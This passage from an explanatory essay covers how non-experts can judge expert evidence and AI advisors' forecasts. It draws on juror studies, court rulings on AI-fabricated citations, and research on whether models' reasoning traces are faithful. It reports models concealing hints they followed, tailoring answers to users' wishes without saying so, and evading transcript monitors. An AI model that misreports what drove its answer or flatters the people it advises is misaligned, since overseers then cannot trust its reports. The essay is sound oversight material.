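A missing control group may be easier to notice than a confound because people compare things every day. Someone who hears that admissions fell by a fifth may ask what happened in other places. To find a confound, the reader has to think of a particular difference that nobody has mentioned.

Cross-examination is supposed to make up for this by pointing out flaws jurors would otherwise miss. It has worked for missing control groups, according to Austin and Kovera (2015), *Cross-examination educates jurors about missing control groups in scientific evidence*. But when Chorn and Kovera tried it on the intelligence test with 192 mock jurors, those who heard the cross-examination judged the test no more accurately than those who did not. In the biased version, the psychologist admitted under questioning that her results might be invalid because she had tested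 only children whom school officials already thought might need remedial classes.

Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, had more success, and they also let their jurors talk to one another. They put 192 students into 32 juries of six. In a case much like Robert Joiner's, two experts disagreed about whether studies on rats linked PCBs to a worker's cancer. One expert's study had a control group, a realistic way of dosing the rats, and peer review, while the other's had none of these.

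Every jury heard lawyers attack both experts over their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for one side. Half the juries also heard a cross-examination about the flaws in the weaker study. After deliberating, jurors who had heard about the flaws rated the weaker expert's credibility at 3.5 on average on a six-point scale, compared with 4.4 among the other jurors. They were also somewhat more confident in the verdict that the better study supported.

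Even so, only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on that verdict within half an hour. The other 19 chose the wrong side or could not agree. Juries spent 80% of their comments about the experts on the substance of the testimony and 14% on matters such as credentials and fees. The juries that spent a larger share on credentials and fees were more likely to get the verdict right. Salerno and colleagues think that jurors who already favored the better expert used these points to win over people who didn't care about control groups. They may be right, but with 32 juries the statistical evidence for the overall link is weak. The link also appeared only where jurors had heard about the flaws, so it gives a lone overseer no reason to judge an advisor by its reputation.

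The weaker study in this experiment had several flaws, including a missing control group, which is the flaw jurors find easiest to see. Jurors may have reacted only to that flaw, without noticing the others.

### Rating the evidence without using it

So far the main difficulty has been noticing flaws. An experiment in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people who recognize good evidence may still not use it.

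They recruited about 400 people online, half with doctorates and half without, and kept around 90 in each of four groups after removing those who had not finished or had failed attention checks. Participants imagined that they were jurors and read short criminal cases. In one, the police question Liam, the 16-year-old son of a man accused of drug trading. Liam is silent at first but later confirms his father's involvement, and the defense argues that suggestive questioning made his testimony unreliable. Participants then read a summary of a memory study, whose result always favored the defense.

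The researchers varied the strength of the study, which had either about 10 participants or about 1,000. Some versions of the summary mentioned preregistration, which means publishing the research plan before collecting data so that it can't be quietly changed to get a better result. Other versions described the research as an original study, a replication (a repeat of an earlier study) or a meta-analysis (a combined analysis of many studies). Before starting, everyone read a glossary of these terms and had to pass a comprehension test on it.

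Participants then rated their confidence in the research and the defendant's guilt, each on a 100-point scale. The table gives the average confidence ratings.

| What changed in the research summary | People with doctorates | People without doctorates |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 participants → about 1,000 (first experiment) | 43 → 70 | 53 → 68 |
| About 10 participants → about 1,000 (second experiment) | 50 → 73 | 54 → 65 |
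| Preregistration not mentioned → mentioned | 55 → 58 | 60 → 60 |
| Original study → replication → meta-analysis | 57 → 62 → 64 | No difference |

People with and without doctorates both trusted large studies more. Preregistration had no effect on the trust of people without doctorates, and the small difference among people with doctorates was inconclusive. Only people with doctorates gave more credit to replications and meta-analyses, even though everyone had just learned what the words meant. Wiechert and colleagues note that ignoring preregistration may be reasonable, since recent evidence suggests preregistered studies in psychology may be no more likely to replicate than others.

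Changing the quality of the research did not reliably change judgments of guilt, and average guilt ratings stayed between 45 and 50 in all four groups. In the second experiment, for example, the results were about 12 times as likely if sample size had no effect on guilt ratings as if it had one, though a few of the other comparisons were inconclusive. People who trusted the research more were no more inclined to think the defendant innocent.

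There may be a sensible explanation. A study can show that leading questions distort memory in general without showing that they distorted Liam's. And a participant who already believed leading questions are risky would have learned little from the study, whether it tested 10 people or 1,000.

The researchers warn against concluding that the quality of research doesn't matter to legal decisions. Their participants decided alone, with nothing at stake and no lawyers arguing. The research they were shown always pointed toward innocence, with no competing evidence, and a single question about guilt may have missed small changes. Each person saw several versions of a case, which makes differences in quality easier to notice than in a real trial. The contrast between 10 and 1,000 participants was extreme, and the doctorates could be in any subject.

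But other research has found the same gap. The attorneys who rated the unreliable intelligence test lower were no more likely to challenge it. Wiechert and colleagues also cite an experiment by LaBat and others in which training made jurors more sensitive to the quality of forensic testimony but did not change their verdicts.

The same could happen to the official, who might decide that ten winters are too few and then sign the lease anyway. To guard against this, the official could write down, before questioning the advisor, which answers would be bad enough to change the decision.

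The confidence ratings are also a reason to be wary of large numbers. Sample size was the one sign of quality that everyone in the experiment responded to, and an overseer can easily count the wrong thing. If the advisor's forecast rests on 400,000 patient records from the same ten winters, the advisor has seen only ten cases of a winter that did or did not exceed capacity, even though "400,000 patient records" sounds much better to the official than "ten winters".

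### When people like the conclusion

The *Daubert* Court told judges to look at the method and not the conclusion, but that may be difficult for anyone who already has an opinion. Koehler tested this in 1993 on scientists with strong views about extrasensory perception. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013) describes the design. Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists, of whom 38% replied, and 131 skeptics, of whom 30% replied. Each received a report of an invented telepathy experiment with either a good or a bad method and either a positive or a negative result. The quality of the method depended on such things as how the experimenters randomized the trials and whether the experiment's judges were blind.

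Scientists in both camps rated the experiment higher when its result agreed with their beliefs. This tendency was slightly stronger among the skeptics, who might expect to be the more careful group, but the difference between the camps was only marginally significant, and only about 40 skeptics replied.

Results also influence journal reviewers, even when the methods are the same. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent 75 reviewers manuscripts with identical procedures and different results, and found a strong bias against results that contradicted the reviewers' own views. In a 2010 trial, Emerson and colleagues gave 210 reviewers at two orthopedics journals one of two versions of a paper. One version reported that a treatment made a difference, and the other reported that it did not. Science News' *Journal bias* reports that both versions had identical methods sections and the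 same five deliberate errors. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a note from the science editors' association EASE, reviewers scored the methods higher in the positive version and found fewer of its errors.

The size of this effect is less certain than its existence. According to Discover magazine, a later experiment by Elson, Huff and Utz found that reviewers prefer statistically significant results, but not by a huge amount.

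People without scientific training can also be swayed by a study's result when they judge its method. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to predict a study's result before reading about it. Those who predicted correctly rated the study's method more highly.

One explanation is that people accept arguments they agree with at face value and closely examine ones they disagree with. Earlier researchers proposed this to explain why supporters and opponents of the death penalty each find their own side's arguments more convincing, and Edwards and Smith (1996) set out to test it. If this is right, people may fairly judge the flaws they find and still reach a biased verdict, because they look for flaws only in arguments they disagree with.

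It is sometimes reasonable to doubt a method because of its result. A scientist with good grounds for thinking telepathy impossible should suspect a hidden mistake in any experiment that seems to show it. *Joiner* allows judges to reason in a similar way when a conclusion goes far beyond the data. But a surprising result does not justify giving a lower mark to a randomization procedure that the report describes in full, and a report with an agreeable result still needs to be read just as carefully.

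If the official dreads asking the county board for money to lease 200 beds, the ten winters will look like a small sample and the vaccination adjustment like guesswork. An official who remembers patients on trolleys in the corridors may find the same method adequate. Because the official has already seen the 70%, a colleague who hasn't could read the stated method, with the forecast and recommendation removed, and note any weaknesses. After that, the two would look at the number together and ask whether the data could support it.

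### What courts do about invented citations

Fabricated references are the easiest fault to find in an expert's report, because anyone can look up a reference. But judges have disagreed about what a fabricated one proves.

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, political operatives challenged a Minnesota law against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. The state's expert was Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies AI and misinformation. He had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to help draft his statement to the court. The statement cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. The state asked to file a corrected version, but in January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused and excluded the whole statement. Drug and Device Law Blog, written by lawyers, quotes her order, in which she wrote that the false citations shattered his credibility. She was troubled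 that he normally used software to check citations in his academic articles but had not done so for a statement he signed under penalty of perjury. Legal AI Governance's online case tracker lists the decision as affirmed on appeal in February 2026.

The second case concerned valsartan, a blood pressure drug contaminated with NDMA, a probable carcinogen. Dr. Sawyer, an expert for one of the patients, gave ten citations that were wrong or referred to sources that did not exist. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Expert Report Admitted Despite AI Hallucinations in Citations* (2025) reports both sides' arguments. The patient's lawyers said the errors were mostly in a two-page section of general background and had no bearing on his analysis. The drug companies replied that he had at first testified that the articles were real, that he had read them, and that he had copied wording from them into his report.

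In September 2025, Thomas Vanaskie, a retired appeals judge serving as the court's special master for such disputes, declined to exclude Sawyer. He held that the opinions were "otherwise the product of reliable scientific methodology." He said the companies could question Sawyer about the citations in front of the jury and might deserve reimbursement for some of their costs.

Provinzino treated the false citations as evidence about the witness, so they counted against everything he said. Vanaskie treated them as a fault in part of a report whose method was otherwise sound. Vanaskie's approach discards less good evidence, but someone has to work out which conclusions depended on the false sources, and the two sides could not agree on that. Provinzino's approach is much easier for a non-expert to apply, but it will sometimes discard a sound analysis because its citations were careless.

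Judges have excluded all or part of an expert's evidence over citation errors made by AI. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal court in Tacoma excluded an expert in *LeDoux v. Outliers* because invented citations made his opinions inherently unreliable. The plaintiff then lacked enough evidence to continue and lost. In a 2025 copyright case against Anthropic, a magistrate judge struck out only one paragraph of an expert's report. The AI model Claude had given an article the wrong title and authors while formatting the citation, but the article existed and a person had found it.

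The appeal against Vanaskie's ruling was never decided, because the patient's case failed over a different expert, a cancer specialist with more than twenty years of clinical experience who blamed NDMA for his liver cancer. O'Toole Scrivo's *New Jersey District Court Excludes Unreliable Plaintiff Expert Testimony* (2026), a law firm's account, explains why Chief Judge Renée Marie Bumb excluded her. The specialist had listed the possible causes and ruled them out one by one, which both sides agreed was a standard approach. But the patient had cirrhosis, the strongest risk factor for this cancer, and she dismissed it as mild. She also ruled out his obesity and diabetes, reasoning that they lead only to cirrhosis, although much research links each of them directly to the cancer. So although the expert with the invented citations had not been excluded, she was excluded because of how she applied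 a standard method.

A false reference is probably weaker evidence of dishonesty in an AI advisor than in Hancock or Sawyer, but it should still count against the advisor. If the vaccination adjustment depends on a nonexistent article, the official should treat the adjustment as unsupported. If the article appears only in a background paragraph, the official can ask for the forecast again without it. In both cases, the official has less reason to trust the advisor on anything that nobody can look up.

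Judges have also found faults in AI-assisted evidence without understanding the technology. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case, a witness used Microsoft's Copilot to calculate damages and could not remember what he had asked it. The judge tried the calculation on Copilot and got three different answers, none of which matched the witness's. In *Celsius Network*, a 2023 bankruptcy case, an AI system produced a 172-page expert report within 72 hours. The judge excluded the report partly because the expert had not reviewed the sources it cited.

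### Whether the experiments are too pessimistic

In these rulings, judges did better than the experiments would suggest. Bumb found serious errors in a specialist's reasoning. She had a hearing and motions from drug companies with a lot of money at stake, whereas the judges in the experiments had a short written summary and no reason to worry about getting it wrong. Judges may well decide real cases better than vignettes, the invented cases researchers use. But the experiments were designed to measure how well judges tell good evidence from bad, and one ruling can't show that, because nobody knows what Bumb would have done with a sound expert.

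Vignettes also make the task easier in some ways. They describe the flaw in plain language on a page or two, while a real expert's report might be long and make the flaw hard to find. An official with an AI advisor is in a fairly similar position to someone reading a vignette, because the official reads a short, fluent account of the advisor's method alone. The main difference is that the official has a real decision to make and may try harder.

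There is limited evidence that training helps. It helped the judges in Kovera and McAuliff's study spot confounds, but not the other two flaws. In the survey by Garrett and colleagues, judges with more training were more likely to see themselves as gatekeepers and reported excluding more evidence, but training was not associated with how they rated the reliability of forensic methods. Training could therefore make overseers stricter without making them better at choosing what to reject. A doctorate does seem to help, but officials who must make a decision within months don't have time to earn one.

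Mock jurors do notice some flaws, such as a missing control group, and they do better still when someone points the flaw out. The official can therefore ask "compared with what?" about every effect the advisor reports. An advisor that says vaccination will reduce admissions by a fifth should be able to name places or years with lower uptake and give the admission figures for them.

Confounds and bias are harder to spot, since people miss them even when the description contains everything they need. Asking the advisor what else could explain a pattern at least makes the advisor responsible for thinking of alternatives. It is unclear whether that would be enough, because most of these experiments gave people a finished description and asked for a judgment. Chorn and Kovera did ask judges what questions they would put to the expert. A small percentage wrote questions that could have exposed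 the problems with the intelligence test, but the judges never received answers, so the experiment could not show whether answers would have helped.

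## Testing whether the stated method produced the answer

All eight questions in the table are about the stated method, so good answers help the official only if the 70% came from that method. The official can test this by asking the advisor the same question many times with one detail changed.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what produced the model's answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other.

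### Why a model's account can differ from what drove its answer

A language model computes each word of an answer from billions of stored numbers, with many calculations running in parallel. If asked how it reached the answer, it writes the explanation by the same process. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that the model has no access to the process behind its prediction, so the explanation is unlikely to come from introspection. They also note that developers train models to give coherent and helpful responses, and that models tend to agree with their users. Both make explanations more convincing, whether or not they are faithful.

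Many models now write a reasoning trace before they answer, so the trace, unlike a later explanation, can influence the answer. But the model can also use the original question directly when it writes the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from question to answer, one through the trace and one that bypasses it. If the official's question mentions how much the lease would cost, that could lower the forecast by the second route while the trace discusses only the ten winters.

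An overseer may see the trace itself, a summary of it, or an explanation that the model wrote afterwards, and it is easy to mistake one for another. For example, Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, says that no setting returns Claude's raw trace. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newest models they must request it. The bed forecast's stated method is probably an explanation written afterwards, because it reached the official as part of the advice.

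Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested how well such explanations match the trace. They asked three models for 50 lists, each with one item that nearly always appeared, such as Albert Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. In Einstein's case, they then planted an instruction in the trace to leave him out because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. With reasons like this in the trace, the expected item fell from over 99% of lists to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model.

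When the researchers asked why the item was missing, 14% to 71% of replies gave the planted reason. When that reason was hatred of humans, only 1% to 18% did. Other replies gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting a diversity of fields. The experiment shows that a model can follow a reason in its own trace and then give a different one when asked. It can't show how often models misreport reasons of their own, because the researchers wrote the planted sentences.

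### Hint experiments

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. According to the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in some biasing feature, which affected the answers but never appeared in the reasoning.

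The same year, Lanham and colleagues altered the trace instead, by cutting it short, adding mistakes or paraphrasing it, and checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model probably hadn't needed the trace. The results varied considerably by task. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* recounts that, within one family of models, a 13-billion-parameter model appeared more faithful than both smaller and larger ones. These models are now several generations old, but researchers still use both designs.

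Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large hint experiment on 12 open-weight models, which are models that anyone can download. It had four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
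4. Count how often the trace acknowledges the hint in those cases.

Since only the hint has changed, it probably caused the switch. A few switches may be accidental, because a model that wavers between two options can change its answer without any hint.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had used this design in 2025. According to Young, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. They also trained models in a setting that rewarded using hints. The models used the hints more but acknowledged this in their traces less than 2% of the time.

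The models Young tested did better overall. Across 498 questions and six types of hint, they switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of it.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged it 79% of the time when it was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, 54% when it was attributed to a professor, and 36%, the lowest rate, when it was that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. An official is much more likely to mention an expert's opinion or the model's own forecast from last week than a stolen answer key, so models acknowledged least often the kinds of hints that are most likely to come up.

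These rates are for traces, which the official may never see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) further analyzes the same experiment, comparing the traces with the final answers. In 55.4% of the cases in which a model followed the hint, words related to the hint appeared in the trace but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4% of cases, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed the hint 819 times, mentioning it in 93% of the traces but in none of the answers.

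Some of this gap may come from how Young counted. The analysis searched for words such as "expert", "source" and "evaluation", which can appear by chance in a trace thousands of words long. Chance matches could hardly explain GPT-OSS-120B's zero, however. An overseer who reads only answers would miss most of the influence that is visible in the traces.

A hint can also change how much the trace matters. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step of a small model's reasoning affected its final answer. Without a hint, the traces typically contained at least one step that made a lasting difference, but with a hint, most contained none. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that the difficulty of the question also affects how much the trace matters. This is probably because a model hardly needs a trace to answer an easy question.

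### How the rate depends on who is scoring

The 69.7% in *Lie to Me* came from asking another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge each trace. When Young instead searched the traces from the same 10,276 cases for telltale phrases and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models, the rate was 82.6%. The phrase search alone gave 74.4%.

The scorers disagreed because they used different criteria. Suppose a trace notes that the professor favors C and then argues for C from chemistry. A phrase search counts this as acknowledging the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint, and it might conclude that the trace presents the chemistry as the reason. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), the procedure that began with a phrase search passed 97% of the traces with a professor hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 passed 54%.

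The choice of scorer also affects which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models under one procedure and seventh under the other. DeepSeek-R1's rate is 39% in Chen and colleagues' study, but 75% or 95% in Young's, depending on the scorer. The two studies also worded their hints differently and may have used different versions of the model, so scoring explains only part of that difference. If a vendor advertises an advisor as "95% faithful" but doesn't say how it measured this, the official learns very little from the figure.

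The better standard depends on what the official wants to know. A mention is enough if the official only wants a warning that something improper may have affected the forecast. To treat the stated method as the source of the 70% forecast, the official needs the stricter standard.

### What unfaithful explanations are still good for

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these experiments make explanations look worse than they are, because an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. No short text can report everything that happened in a huge parallel computation. At least 80% of the traces from the three small models they tested failed the hint test, but many of those traces passed other tests. For one model, at least half of the failed traces they could examine contained a reasoning step that affected the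 answer.

They also sampled each model repeatedly and counted how often at least one trace mentioned the hint. With 16 attempts and a professor hint, the figure for one model approached 90%. An overseer usually reads only one explanation, though, and would see the hint mentioned less often. If all the questions were alike, a model that mentioned the hint only 13% of the time would reach 90% in 16 attempts. For two other kinds of hint, extra attempts made almost no difference.

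Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took a different approach. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. In one task, a model decides from a short description whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Other models then predict its answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

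(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they add 9 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. This measure is probably better than hint experiments for judging how a model explains its answers when nobody is trying to mislead it. It may also remain useful for longer, since Mayne and colleagues point out that newer models are less likely to be swayed by planted hints.

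However, explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped almost as much. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 36% with a model's own explanations and 32% with another model's. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a sensible account of the case, and only a little from the model's self-knowledge.

About 7% of frontier models' explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five models making predictions got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that it avoids taking active measures when the numbers are equal, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

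METR, which evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that traces can be informative even when they are unfaithful, as Young notes. Someone watching for misconduct only needs to be able to spot it in the traces reasonably often, even if they don't give a complete account of the computation. In the same way, finding the official's worry about cost in a trace is a useful warning, but not finding it is only weak evidence that the worry had no effect.

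### Changing an input that should matter

The official doesn't have to rely on average rates for other models, because it is possible to test this advisor on this forecast. Suppose the advisor gives these rules when the official asks how it made its adjustments:

- Demand exceeded capacity in seven of the last ten winters, so the odds start at 7 to 3.
- Vaccination uptake is 45% this October, ten percentage points above the ten-winter average. Each extra ten points divides the odds by 1.5.
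- Early case counts are high, which multiplies the odds by 1.5.

The two adjustments cancel out, leaving 70%. The rules also determine what the forecast should be with other inputs. If uptake were 35%, there would be no vaccination adjustment, and the odds would be 10.5 to 3, or about 78%.

To test this, the official asks for the forecast ten times with the true figure and ten times with 35%, each time in a new conversation. The official shouldn't ask how the forecast would change, because the advisor could answer by applying its stated rule. The false figure should also be realistic, because an uptake of 0% might make the advisor behave strangely in ways that reveal little about the real forecast.

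Suppose these are the results:

| Uptake given to the advisor | Ten forecasts (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 70, 66, 74, 71, 63, 72, 68, 76, 69, 71 | 70 |
| 35% | 79, 74, 81, 77, 83, 78, 72, 80, 76, 80 | 78 |

The averages differ by 8 points (95% confidence interval about 5 to 11), which fits the stated rule. One run of each might have misled the official, because the highest forecast in the top row is above the lowest in the bottom row.

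If the average had stayed at 70%, the official could conclude that the advisor wasn't applying its vaccination rule. If it had risen to 90%, uptake would matter much more than the advisor had said. A rise to 78% supports the stated method without proving it. Any model trained on text about vaccines might raise its forecast when uptake falls, so the size of the change is better evidence than its direction. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly says that when an answer responds dependably to well-chosen changes, it is more likely, though not certain, that the trace played a part in producing it.

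### Changing an input that should not matter

The official can also change something the stated method leaves out, most importantly the answer the official hopes for. This test should use the forecast rather than the recommendation. Hoping to avoid the lease might reasonably affect the recommendation, since it may reflect a tight budget, but it can't affect how many people will fall ill.

Suppose the official asks for the forecast 20 times as before and 20 times with an extra sentence, "I'm hoping we won't need to lease any beds this year." The forecasts average 70% without the sentence and 61% with it. If each set has a standard deviation of 5 points, the confidence interval for the drop is about 6 to 12 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

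The official then reads the 20 explanations that came with the lower forecasts. Four mention the hope. Most of the rest describe the early case counts as ordinary and don't adjust for them, so the stated rules give 61%. Each of these explanations would look reasonable on its own. The official could find the problem only by comparing them with the first 20. The comparison also shows that the method is weakest in judging when case counts are high. The advisor has no fixed rule for this, so someone else should set one.

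Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, ran a similar test on 15 open-weight models. They asked each model for its opinion on questions such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and gave it evidence of what the user would prefer. Sometimes a summary stated the preference directly, and sometimes the model had to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history. The evidence came either in the user's message or through a tool, such as a mailbox search.

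Between 43% and 58% of answers took the user's side. Some may have done so by coincidence, although the researchers counted only questions on which the model took no firm position without evidence of the user's preference. All 15 models were less likely to write in the trace that they were tailoring the answer when they had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it. They were also less likely to do so when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in a message, by 8 to 77 percentage points depending on the model.

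An advisor with access to the official's email might therefore learn of the hope from a complaint to a colleague and never mention it. The official could repeat the test with the complaint placed in the mailbox instead of in the question. Telling the advisor to name its sources may not help. When Gema and colleagues gave models that instruction, the gap in unreported tailoring between evidence in the user's message and evidence from a tool narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models did more unreported tailoring when the evidence was in the user's message.

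Another AI system reading the transcripts would probably miss many cases. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna rate transcripts for signs of tailoring. It scored 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and reading the trace as well as the answer added at most 0.02. Changing the input and comparing the forecasts works even if the advisor leaves no written sign of the influence.

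### How many runs are enough

The number of runs depends on how much the forecast varies when nothing has changed. The official can find this out by asking the original question about ten times and having a spreadsheet calculate the standard deviation, s. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of d points at the usual 5% significance level, the official needs roughly

n = 16 × (s / d)²

runs with each version of the question, plus one or two if n is small. The table gives approximate numbers.

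| Standard deviation of repeated forecasts | Runs per version for a 10-point shift | For a 5-point shift | For a 2-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 4 | 12 | 64 |
| 8 points | 12 | 42 | 250 |

The official should decide how large a shift would matter before choosing the number of runs. A two-point shift is seldom worth trying to detect, because a change from 70% to 68% wouldn't affect the lease. But too few runs can make a bad advisor look good. If three runs of each version show no clear difference, the official's hope might still be moving the forecast by ten points.

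An official who doesn't want to calculate anything can run each version four times. If all four forecasts from one version are higher than all four from the other, the difference is probably real, because chance alone would separate them this completely only about 3% of the time.

Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that removing a comma can be enough to change a model's output, so it is risky to attribute a shift to the one fact that changed. Repeating the same question won't show whether its wording matters, but the official can write the question in several ways and try both uptake figures with each wording. If the forecast rises by about eight points every time, the wording is probably not responsible.

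### When it does not matter what produced the forecast

The official can stop worrying about faithfulness if someone who hasn't seen the forecast can reproduce it from the stated method. Suppose a hospital statistician gets the admissions records and the advisor's rules, but not the 70%. The statistician starts with odds of 7 to 3, makes both adjustments and also arrives at 70%. The forecast then follows from a known method, which the statistician can judge on its merits even if the advisor guessed the number and invented the method afterwards.

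If the statistician thinks this October's case counts are ordinary, the stated method gives 61%, and the official would have no reason to prefer the advisor's 70%. If the advisor had promised only "a moderate adjustment for vaccination", the statistician couldn't have re-run the method, and the official would have to go back to testing the advisor.

Zaman and Srivastava use much the same standard, judging an explanation detailed enough if an outside observer could reproduce the prediction from it. Meeting this standard is enough for the lease, but it doesn't make an explanation faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* points out that a trace may contain enough to determine the answer even if the model never relied on it.

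A second AI system might be able to do the re-run. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes a training method based on a similar idea. One model writes a reasoning trace, and other models receive part of it and continue to an answer. Rewarding the first model for reasoning that the others could follow improved its results on three measures of faithfulness, and its answers also became more accurate. In a re-run, the second system should not see the original forecast, and it should apply the advisor's rules without adding its own.

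Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating a model's explanation as an argument for people to evaluate. They also warn that acting on an unfaithful explanation is unsafe. That warning makes sense when the overseer has only the explanation, but it matters much less once someone has independently reproduced the forecast. The method could still be bad, since even a faithful explanation can describe a mistake.

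A re-run also can't show why the advisor chose this method over others. Suppose demand exceeded capacity in only one of the five winters before the last ten. Using all fifteen winters would then give a starting figure of 53% instead of 70%. There may be a good reason to leave out the older winters, such as a hospital that has since closed. But an advisor influenced by someone's hopes could also pick the period that gives the answer that person wants, and the re-run would reproduce that answer exactly. The official should therefore ask the statistician to try other reasonable periods and adjustments and see how much the forecast changes.

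## How explanations win trust for wrong answers

The official will usually read the advisor's explanation before anyone has tested it or re-run the method. A clear and sensible explanation may make the official more likely to accept a wrong forecast. False trust means accepting a wrong answer because of its explanation.

### An experiment with answers people could not check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people in roughly the official's position, who knew enough to follow an explanation but seldom enough to solve the problem. They recruited 125 high school graduates online and gave each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from the AI model DeepSeek R1, and participants had to decide whether it was correct.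 Four of the eight answers were correct. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for every correct judgment.

The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw one of the following:

- R1's full reasoning trace;
- a short summary of the trace by another model;
- a one-sided explanation, which another model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was right; or
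- a two-sided explanation, also written afterwards, with reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Judgments that were right | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 46% | 54% | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 46% | 60% | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 49% | 56% | 44% |
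| One-sided explanation | 74% | 42% | 58% | 44% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 53% | 60% | 41% |

The last column is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Half the answers were wrong, so someone who guessed would score about 50%. The measure also counts wrong answers that people would have accepted without any explanation, so the group that saw no explanation could have the highest figure.

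Palod and colleagues found that every kind of explanation led to more right judgments than the answer alone. People who read traces accepted many more correct answers than people who saw only the answer, and caught wrong answers equally often. Only the one-sided explanation left people worse at catching wrong answers. These results are more favorable to explanations than the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them.

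The two-sided explanation led to the least false trust and the most errors caught. The paper calls it the only kind that helped people both accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones, but the summaries did this too, by smaller margins. None of these differences is reliable, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. For example, people caught errors 7 points more often with two-sided explanations than with no explanation, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 21 points.

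If the advantage is real, the most likely reason is that a case against the answer gives people specific mistakes to look for. Palod and colleagues compare it to peer review, in which an editor reads about a paper's strengths and weaknesses before deciding. In their sample problem, the AI's answer to an integral is right, and the case against it lists ways the calculation could have gone wrong, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, but identifies no actual error. A careful reader might take the weak objections as a sign that the answer is right. But two-sided explanations could also be up to twice as long as one-sided ones, and the extra reading may have slowed people down and made them more careful.

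### How familiarity changed the result

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might work it out with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows how often their judgments were right in each case.

| Shown with the answer | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 47% | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 64% | 62% | 59% |
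| Summary of the trace | 79% | 52% | 57% |
| One-sided explanation | 77% | 61% | 51% |
| Two-sided explanation | 62% | 64% | 57% |

People who knew the solution did best with no explanation and worst with a two-sided one. People who had some idea of how to proceed did best with two-sided explanations. Among those who could not solve the problem, false trust was 44% with reasoning traces, 46% with two-sided explanations and 54% with one-sided ones. These groups are even smaller, so a gap of two or three points means nothing. The poor result for one-sided explanations matters more, because AI advisors normally give that kind.

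A county official may fall into a different column for each part of the forecast. The official may know which hospital closed for repairs, have a rough idea whether last winter was typical, and have no idea how large the vaccination adjustment should be.

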